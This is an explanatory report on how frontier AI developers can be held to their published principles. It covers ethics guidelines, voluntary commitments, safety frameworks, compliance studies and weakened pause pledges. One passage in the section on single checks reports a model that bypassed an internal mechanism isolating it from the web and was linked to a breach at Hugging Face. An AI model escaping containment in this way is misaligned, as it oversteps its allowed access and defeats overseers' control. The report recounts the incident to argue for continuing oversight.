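# Holding advanced AI developers to account after they publish their principles

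## What have AI developers promised, and what does continuing oversight mean?

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are among the most capable yet built. A model is the trained program that underlies a product such as a chatbot. Over the past decade these companies, along with governments, professional bodies and campaign groups, have published many statements about how organisations ought to build and use AI. Some are little more than lists of values, such as fairness or safety. Others set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most carry no legal penalty, so accountability depends on who can check a developer's conduct against its published statements, and on what happens to the developer when the two differ.

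### Developer, deployer, user and regulator

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to help patients book appointments. A technology company, the developer, trained the model behind the chatbot, and the hospital pays for access to it. The hospital is the deployer, a business or public body that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. A patient who types in a question and a receptionist who relies on the answer are both users. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over some part of the arrangement. One regulator may license medical devices and another may enforce data-protection law, but there may be none whose job is to watch the developer.

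In practice, the roles are often less clear. A software firm may buy access to the model, adapt it and sell the result to the hospital, which makes the firm partly a developer and partly a deployer. Some of the people at risk have no role at all. A patient who has never used the chatbot can lose a place on a waiting list because a clerk trusted it. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes how responsibility for a harm spreads across data providers, developers, deployers and users until it may rest with nobody, which is known as the "problem of many hands". European Union law deals with part of this problem by giving separate duties to the "provider" of a system and to its deployer.

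### Ethics principles

The vaguest promises are ethics principles, statements of general values that an organisation says will guide its AI work. The best-known set comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. It contains five principles:

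- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's accountability principle, which member governments expanded in 2024, covers everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. They should answer for the system's proper functioning, keep its data and the decisions behind it traceable, and manage risk at each phase "on an ongoing basis". They should do this according to their roles, the context and the "state of the art", but the text doesn't name anyone to decide what those phrases require of a particular company. OECD recommendations are also not legally binding. The OECD describes them as political commitments that adherents are expected to do their best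 to meet.

Many other bodies were writing principles at the same time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 19 of them from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and sorted their contents under eleven values. Transparency came up most often, in 73 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in only six.

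The documents agree less than those counts suggest, because they often use the same word for different requirements. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that some documents called for disclosure of source code, and others for disclosure of how developers use data, what a system's limitations are, who is responsible for it, or how much money was invested in it. A developer could therefore meet one of these requirements and none of the others. The proposed remedies also differed. Audits were proposed mainly by data-protection offices and non-profit organisations, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

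Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) had already tried to condense the field's principles in *AI4People*. They reviewed six prominent sets, including one from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California and one from a UK House of Lords committee. Most of the 47 principles in these sets fitted under four headings long familiar in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The group added a fifth, explicability, meaning both that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for how it works.

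Later counts are higher, but they do not measure the same thing. In April 2020, Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* reported more than 160 guidelines in an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions. Jafari and colleagues still gave "over 160" in 2026. The *Worldwide AI Ethics* database holds 200 documents, but it includes governance policies as well as ethical guidelines. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts more than 600 documents, including policy recommendations and strategy reports. These figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, but they do show that AI principles are plentiful.

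### Codes, commitments and company policies

Codes of conduct that governments broker are somewhat more specific. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing for risks before and throughout deployment, using outside testers as well as staff, monitoring for incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment, and publishing a report on the capabilities and limitations of each significant new release. An outsider could in principle see whether a company does these things, but the developer still decides how much testing is enough.

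A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise that a named company makes, often to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House obtained a round of these in 2023. The newest is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

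Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signatories endorsed the idea that each developer should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and that can block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an external auditor should verify that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. Several of the six companies' existing practices matched parts of this. The signatories read the accord differently from the administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported, while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

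Developers also write safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company will put certain protections in place before it releases the model. A conditional commitment is far easier to check than a promise to be safe, but the framework is the company's own document, so the company can change the condition or the response.

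The most detailed documents concern the model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how a model should treat the people it deals with, including which requests it should refuse and whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more from one of these than from any list of values. But these documents describe the behaviour the developer wants, which training does not reliably produce, so someone still has to test the model.

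As AI developers' promises have become more specific, the vocabulary has moved from ethics to safety, at least at OpenAI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" came up 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The paper describes a narrowing of focus and argues that OpenAI's executives have stressed catastrophic risks while drawing attention away from nearer concerns such as job losses. Word counts can't show how a company behaves, but they matter for accountability because a developer that promises only to prevent catastrophes gives critics little to hold it to on fairness or privacy.

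### The four tasks of oversight

Suppose a patient tells the hospital's chatbot about chest pain and the chatbot offers a routine appointment in three weeks. Somebody has to do four tasks to deal with this properly.

1. **Setting a standard.** Someone must have decided beforehand what the chatbot should do, for instance direct every mention of chest pain to the emergency line.
2. **Obtaining information.** Someone needs the record of the conversation, the results of earlier tests, and the version of the model that was running that day. The hospital holds some of this and the developer holds the rest.
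3. **Judging conduct.** Someone must decide whether the failure breached the standard, and whether the fault lay with the developer's model or with the way the hospital set it up.
4. **Imposing a consequence.** Someone must be able to order a repair, take the chatbot offline or make the responsible party pay.

A published principle does at most the first of these. "AI systems should be safe" barely does that, because it doesn't specify whether one bad answer in ten thousand is acceptable. Of the more than 160 guidelines in the AlgorithmWatch inventory, Haas and Gießler found only ten with practical enforcement mechanisms. Hagendorff, who analysed 22 of the major guidelines, likewise writes that AI ethics as a field "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

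In its introduction to the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, AlgorithmWatch argues that a public vow is "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the organisation to it. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a published promise to none. But outside critics can judge only what they can see, and the developer usually holds the test results and internal records that would show whether it has kept its promise. AlgorithmWatch puts the burden of proof on organisations that make such vows, and considers it fair to treat a vow as window-dressing if no governance mechanism backs it.

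The September 2026 accord goes further than a principle because an outside auditor would obtain information and form a judgement. However, representatives of the signatory companies will meet to work out the standards, Deutscher reported, and a committee of each company's own board will oversee the correction of any faults. The only hint of outside consequences is what Basu calls a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

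### Why a single check is not enough

Performing the four tasks once, thoroughly, before a model goes on sale can catch many problems, but it covers only one version of the model at one moment. The United States already has something close to this. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in 2026, the federal government can vet the most advanced systems for national-security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026).

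Models change after that moment. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, points out that developers continuously fine-tune models (train them further on selected material) and redeploy them. If the hospital tested its chatbot on 500 sample questions in March and the developer replaced the underlying model in April, the March results no longer describe the chatbot in use, and the hospital may not know it. Even a model that stays the same can perform worse when circumstances change, such as when a clinic moves or the advice on a medicine is revised.

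A check at release also comes too late for some risks. Developers use new models for their own software work and research before customers see them, a practice known as internal deployment. A capable model with access to a company's computers can do damage at that stage. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that a model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Deutscher does not say whether that model was already on sale, but because the mechanism was internal to OpenAI, a test of the public product might not have covered it.

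People also use these systems in ways nobody tested. The developer tested a general-purpose model and the hospital tested an appointment system, but perhaps neither tried what happens when a frightened patient treats it as a doctor. Governments revised the OECD principles in 2024 to address this sort of gap, extending them to uses outside a system's intended purpose and to deliberate and accidental misuse. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, so much of the evidence appears only after release, in logs and complaints.

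Continuing oversight means that someone performs the four tasks repeatedly for as long as a model is in use, including use inside the company that made it. The OECD requires much less frequent review of its own recommendation. Its digital policy committee must report on how the recommendation is being carried out within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. A developer could release and retire several models between two reports, though that pace may be sensible for reviewing a text.

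Developers make many small changes, and fully examining every one would stop work without making anyone much safer. One answer is to decide in advance which changes or test results require a new check. Catapang proposes "gates" at each stage from data collection to monitoring after release. These are measurable thresholds that determine whether a model goes forward or the company rolls it back, with a record that an auditor can inspect. Catapang does not yet claim that this design works better than existing approaches. The design also leaves open who sets the thresholds, and a developer that sets its own can loosen them when a model is about to fail.

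## Why do published principles not settle what developers do?

Doctors also work under short, abstract principles. Floridi and colleagues sorted AI principles under headings from medical ethics, where the same principles have shaped how students train and how hospitals make decisions. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles succeed in medicine because it also has four things: common aims and a duty to the patient, a professional history that has produced norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He argued that AI development had none of them. Some of that has changed since 2019.

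### Medicine and AI development compared

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health. The law reinforces this with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act loyally for someone who depends on one's expertise and cannot easily check it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example that without this duty, patients could undergo needless surgery because they can't be expected to know that a treatment is wrong for them.

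A developer's position is different because its customer is the hospital, not the patient typing into the chatbot, and because companies, as Mittelstadt points out, owe their main duties to shareholders. He concedes that hospitals face financial pressure too, but strict regulation limits how far they can put money before patients. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This weakens the point about shareholders a little, but users have no right to enforce that purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution give instructions to models, which do not create a duty that the company owes to a patient.

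Medicine's norms took a long time to develop, and some came out of disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' choices grew later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

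AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared history comparable to medicine's. The codes of their main professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. Developers also rarely meet the people their systems harm, and Mittelstadt cites research suggesting that such distance makes unethical conduct more likely. Frontier AI companies have since written detailed safety frameworks, which could begin a professional tradition. For now, an engineer who moves from OpenAI to Google works under a different company's framework, whereas a doctor who changes hospitals keeps the same basic obligations. Because there are only a few frontier companies, they may be able to agree on common norms more easily than the whole software industry could.

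The third condition is a method for putting principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason from "justice" or "autonomy" at the bedside, because ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies have already turned those words into rules and precedents. Someone has to do the same for AI, and agreeing on a principle does not justify any particular interpretation of it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to predict which patients will miss appointments, and one group of patients really does miss more of them. One team might call the system fair if a score of, say, 30 per cent means a 30 per cent risk in both groups. Another might require it to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. No system can meet both definitions unless its predictions are perfect.

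Developers have many tools for putting principles into practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) lists an overabundance of tools among five explanations for the gap between principles and practices. But Mittelstadt found a lack of evidence that such methods work in commercial development, since researchers had mostly tried them in universities. Safety frameworks, with their conditional commitments, come closest to a working method, but they do not address most questions of fairness and privacy. Where these frameworks do not apply, teams still improvise. Nine AI practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described individual teams and companies setting their own definitions of fairness and transparency.

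Accountability has changed most since Mittelstadt wrote, because the European Union's AI Act now imposes enforceable duties on companies. The United States has no comparable federal law. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, but most countries let software engineers work without one, so expulsion from the ACM or the IEEE doesn't end a career. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, which would put individual careers at stake.

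Research on professional codes suggests that accountability matters a great deal. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. In an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, software developers and students who were told to consider the ACM's code responded no differently from a control group.

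Comparing AI development with medicine alone cannot show which of the four conditions are necessary. If enforcement matters most, governments could make AI principles effective without waiting for AI development to become a profession like medicine. If the shared aim matters most, enforcement may lead companies to follow the letter of a rule and look for ways around it. Mittelstadt explains why principles need support better than he shows how much support would be enough.

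### Three policies that satisfy "transparency"

Philosophers call ideas such as fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", because reasonable people disagree about what they require. The disagreement often stays hidden until someone has to act. Transparency sounds more technical, but Jobin and colleagues found the same difficulty there. Three companies competing to supply the hospital's chatbot could each build a policy on the word:

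- **Company A** publishes the model itself, including its code and the numerical weights that training produced. Anyone may examine it.
- **Company B** lets only vetted auditors examine the model, under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes a summary of what they find. It forbids wider release because attackers could misuse the model.
- **Company C** lets no outsider examine the model. It tells patients that they are talking to a machine and attaches a plain-language reason to each answer.

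These three policies disagree about who may examine a model, so no company could follow more than one of them for the same model. Yet a company that followed any one of them could truthfully claim to practise transparency.

The choice matters once the chatbot has offered a patient with chest pain a routine appointment. An independent researcher could use Company A's model weights to try to reproduce the failure, but the patient would learn little from them. Company B's auditors could investigate, but the public would have to trust their summary. Company C would give the patient a written reason for the chatbot's response, but nobody outside the company could check whether it described what the model had actually done. Each policy gives a different group the means to hold the company to account, and the principle doesn't specify which to choose.

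### Are principles useless?

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, asks whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not." A company that ignores its guidelines may damage its reputation or lose membership of a professional body, but Hagendorff considers both threats weak. He adds that weak enforcement is part of the guidelines' appeal to companies, because publishing them suggests to legislators that self-governance is enough and no specific laws are needed.

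Hagendorff also noticed that the guidelines favour values that engineers have addressed, or could address, with technical fixes. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in nearly 80 per cent of them. A company can install a bias-measuring tool without asking whether it should sell the product at all. But Hagendorff's argument was theoretical. He did not measure how companies would have behaved without guidelines, or show that a particular legislature dropped a law because of them.

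Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word such as "sustainability" to suit plans it has already made; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because universities teach future developers little ethics and technology companies often have poor cultures. Munn cites interviews at five companies in which every participant called ethics important but said their development practices did not take it into account. The principles are toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn regards them as a distraction that takes limited money and attention from better work, such as work on accuracy and auditing.

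Auditing cannot easily replace principles, though, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and many ethics guidelines already call for audits. A guideline can also make a broad word specific by requiring the developer to choose a meaning, record the reasons and publish the choice. Company C would then have to state that it lets no outsider examine its model, and the hospital could buy from Company B instead.

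Principles can also influence law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the preamble to the AI Act refers to them and their seven principles. This shows that legislators drew on the guidelines, though not that the Act would have been weaker without them. Law can also come before principles, as in American medical research, where the National Research Act set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

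AlgorithmWatch has argued that a published principle also gives employees and outside critics something to cite. Mittelstadt saw some hope in protests by Google employees in 2018, but warned that people who put the public interest before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. The more specific a principle is, the more it helps them. An employee of Company C who objected to its secrecy could not prove a breach of "transparency", but if the company had promised an annual outside examination of its model, the employee would only need to show that none had taken place.

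The evidence suggests that principles change little unless someone makes them specific and has the power to enforce them, so calling them "useless" is too strong.

### Where ethical concerns get lost

Schiff and colleagues proposed closing the gap between principles and practices with impact assessments, and other researchers have offered toolkits and checklists. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think the idea of a gap is part of the problem. It implies that principles and practice are separate, that work moves in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes along the way. They did fieldwork with three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were reworking their principles and practices. They found instead that people worked on the two together, moved back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed.

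This may explain why the many toolkits available have not solved the problem. But three startups already engaged in this work are a poor guide to a frontier developer with thousands of staff, where one department may write the principles and another may train the models. At that scale, the old view that there is a gap between principles and practice could be fairly accurate.

Principles may also narrow as people apply them. *The Narrowing of Values*, from the University of Helsinki, treats some narrowing as inevitable, since nobody can take every action a principle might suggest, and notes that it can happen without bad intent. It proposes asking how reversible the narrowing is when outsiders complain. Company C, for instance, has narrowed transparency to a label and an explanation. The test would be whether it reconsidered when a patients' group asked for more.

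*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 with 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. The field is a useful test because most people in it share a strong ethical purpose, so indifference is unlikely to explain what goes wrong. Do-Ngoc and Carmel compared how participants justified their decisions and identified four stages at which a concern can disappear.

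| Stage | How a concern drops out | Example from the interviews | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it as a problem | A participant in data-driven investigations had little to add when asked about racial profiling | Include affected people when defining the problem |
| Judgement | Another priority outweighs it | A specialist in company risk ratings said that revenue had to come first | Record the trade-off, who made it and why |
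| Action | People lack the means to act, or pass responsibility on | A technology developer said that ethics was a matter for whoever applies the technology | Provide resources and authority, and assign responsibilities clearly |
| Building and upkeep | The design captures only part of it, or the tool falls out of use | Some tools lapsed after staff left | Review what the design kept or dropped, and fund its maintenance |

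Some concerns did survive all four stages. One team refused to let a screening tool for workers collect photographs, although frontline practitioners wanted them, because the team judged the risk of harm too great. Another team assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so it built a support chatbot with no user accounts, a quick-exit button, and a reset after two hours of inactivity. In contrast, a participant who worked in intelligence saw privacy mainly as protecting data already held, and thought wide use of personal data was justified when people were being exploited.

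People were better able to act on a concern when they had time and money, experience of more than one professional setting, and a mandate that allowed them to refuse. Ethics training would help mainly at the first stage, but an engineer who has already recognised a danger and cannot delay a release needs authority. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* also identifies a barrier in dividing AI work into modules, like links in a supply chain. The developer who left ethics to whoever applies the technology is an example.

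Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what participants told them and did not watch anyone build a system. They interviewed no trafficking survivors. They chose a small, varied sample to develop a theory, so the sample cannot show how often concerns disappear at each stage, least of all at a frontier developer.

### Competitive pressure

Frontier developers also have rivals. Suppose a reviewer finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and asks for a two-month delay. The delay is fairly certain to hurt the company, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime. The harm from launching on schedule is uncertain and would fall mostly on people outside the company. Managers who sincerely believe in the company's principles could still overrule the reviewer.

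Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for this loss of influence by people and procedures that formally remain in place. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. In Frimpong's account, competition shortens the time for review and pushes managers to put deployment first. Responsibility is spread across engineering, legal, policy and product teams, and ethics staff can advise but not stop a decision. All of this may happen without any change to the company's public commitments.

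Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. The evidence on Google includes the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and reports of cuts to ethics functions. The evidence on OpenAI includes the departure of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. Frimpong concludes that Meta's oversight often reacted to problems after deployment. Microsoft had well-developed review procedures before the recent boom and showed less visible conflict, but Frimpong argues that rapid deployment exposed it to the same pressure.

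The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison can't establish that competition caused the loss of influence. Frimpong chose the four companies partly because they had documented controversies and faced strong competition. He included no company under little pressure, and none whose reviewers kept their authority, to compare them with. Evidence that Microsoft faced pressure also doesn't show that its reviewers lost influence. The timing at Google is another problem, because Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the generative AI race that Frimpong emphasises. Frimpong coded all the material alone and had no internal records. He presents the result as a framework for further research rather than a finding about the whole industry.

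Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. Malone-Gawu's interviewees described deadlines and budgets weakening their intention to design responsibly. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites several surveys in which AI developers reported pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of ethics. This evidence is self-reported, but it comes from more than one group of researchers.

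Customers could in theory put pressure on developers by choosing companies that behave better. Carroll and colleagues asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. On average, participants favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, but the largest group, 47 per cent of them, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. Such demand gives a company only a modest reason to delay a product, and buyers often cannot tell which companies have kept their principles.

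Scores for how well companies keep their promises can show that a company broke one, but rarely why. A better test of Frimpong's explanation would use internal records to compare how often reviewers delayed or changed a release before and after a rival's launch. Frimpong recommends that regulators look at whether reviewers can veto a deployment, whom they report to, and how independent they are of the people selling the product.

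## How far do companies keep the promises they publish?

The most thorough attempt to score AI companies against their own promises covers the voluntary commitments the White House obtained under President Biden. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what all 16 had published about their conduct by the end of 2024 and found evidence, on average, for 53 per cent of what a company had promised.

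### Scoring the White House commitments

All the companies made essentially the same eight commitments, none of which specified how much a company had to do to meet it. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken from the White House text.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack models deliberately to find dangers ("red-teaming"), using staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
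| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

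In the third commitment, for example, the companies promised to protect their models' weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers checked three things: whether each company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting threats from insiders, and limits access to people whose jobs require it. They found evidence of the first and third in OpenAI's public documents, so OpenAI scored 67 per cent. They found evidence of none of the three in Meta's, so Meta scored zero.

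Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. If two people using the same rubric read a promise differently, the company and the public probably will too.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the evidence cutoff. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business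 practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are little evidence of whether signing changed anything, and the study could not show what the companies would have done without signing.

The paper has two averages for model-weight security because it scores the data-analysis company Palantir inconsistently. Its summary puts Palantir and ten other companies at zero, for an average of 17 per cent. Its detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Model-weight security had the lowest average of the eight on either figure.

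### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. They used only what companies had chosen to publish, not leaks or news reports. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish how they were doing. Meta may have guarded its unreleased weights well without saying so publicly. It could have had a good reason, since a detailed account of a security system helps anyone trying to defeat it. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much risk.

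A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting their safety evaluations. The other 11 scored zero. This is the closest the study comes to listing broken promises, though a company might reply that it had released nothing the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

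Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models passed all four indicators on marking AI-generated content, worth 13 percentage points of their total, because they had nothing to mark. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

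Several companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information, but the researchers wanted companies to share something beyond what was already public. They had a higher opinion of a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Critics can use such a page as a starting point, though it doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

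### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This promise is much easier to check. Four more companies signed up later.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had clearly done what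 they said they would.

Two of the missing frameworks were still missing in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The two companies were Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

Anyone can find out whether a company has a framework, but it is harder to find out whether the company follows it. Anthropic told the institute that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still putting theirs into practice two years after the Seoul summit. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true.

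### What the safety ratings measure

The index is the most recent broad rating of AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and the quality of safety frameworks. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

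Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

OpenAI's C and its 83 per cent from Wang and colleagues measure different things. The earlier study gave a point if there was any adequate evidence of a step. The index's panel judged whether the steps were good enough for the risks, and did so 18 months later, when the models were far more capable.

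The grades also do not track whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it completed the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both without breaking a promise. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

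The evidence behind the grades is often more useful than the grades. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This did not break the White House commitments, which concerned safety before public release, but it meant that staff were using the model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. In its framework, Meta promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, but it had not done so by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence. Google DeepMind and xAI had no detailed specification either, though the institute records no promise from them to write one.

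### Rewriting the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Four appeared between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more have followed since February 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because a policy written for the models of 2023 would miss much of what models can do now. But an outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to its framework has to know which version was in force on the day in question.

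The revisions that have drawn most criticism concern pausing. Earlier frameworks committed developers to stop if a model came near certain danger levels and the right protections were not ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own:

- **Anthropic** replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what competitors do.
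- **OpenAI** left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- **Google DeepMind** in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- **Meta** also retreated from its pause commitments, in the judgement of the index's reviewers.

Other parts of the same frameworks became stricter or fuller. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and internal deployment. Meta's framework now describes in more detail how a model might cause harm. Anthropic's commits the company to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures. The institute notes that companies updated these documents as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the new detail is not purely voluntary. One reviewer nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat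 on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Companies cite competition as the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if several well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

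There is a reasonable argument for pausing only as part of an agreement with other developers. If the most careful developer stops alone, the others may carry on, and the same dangerous model then comes from a company that takes fewer precautions. But no such agreement exists, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Until someone writes the agreement, outsiders can't check a pledge to join it the way they could check a pledge to pause alone.

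The new position is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. When the UK government announced them, it reported that companies had agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Its summary included no exception for rivals' actions. A company could argue that "sufficiently" leaves room for one, because a model adds little risk if a competitor has already released something similar. On that reading, the promise would weaken as competition intensified.

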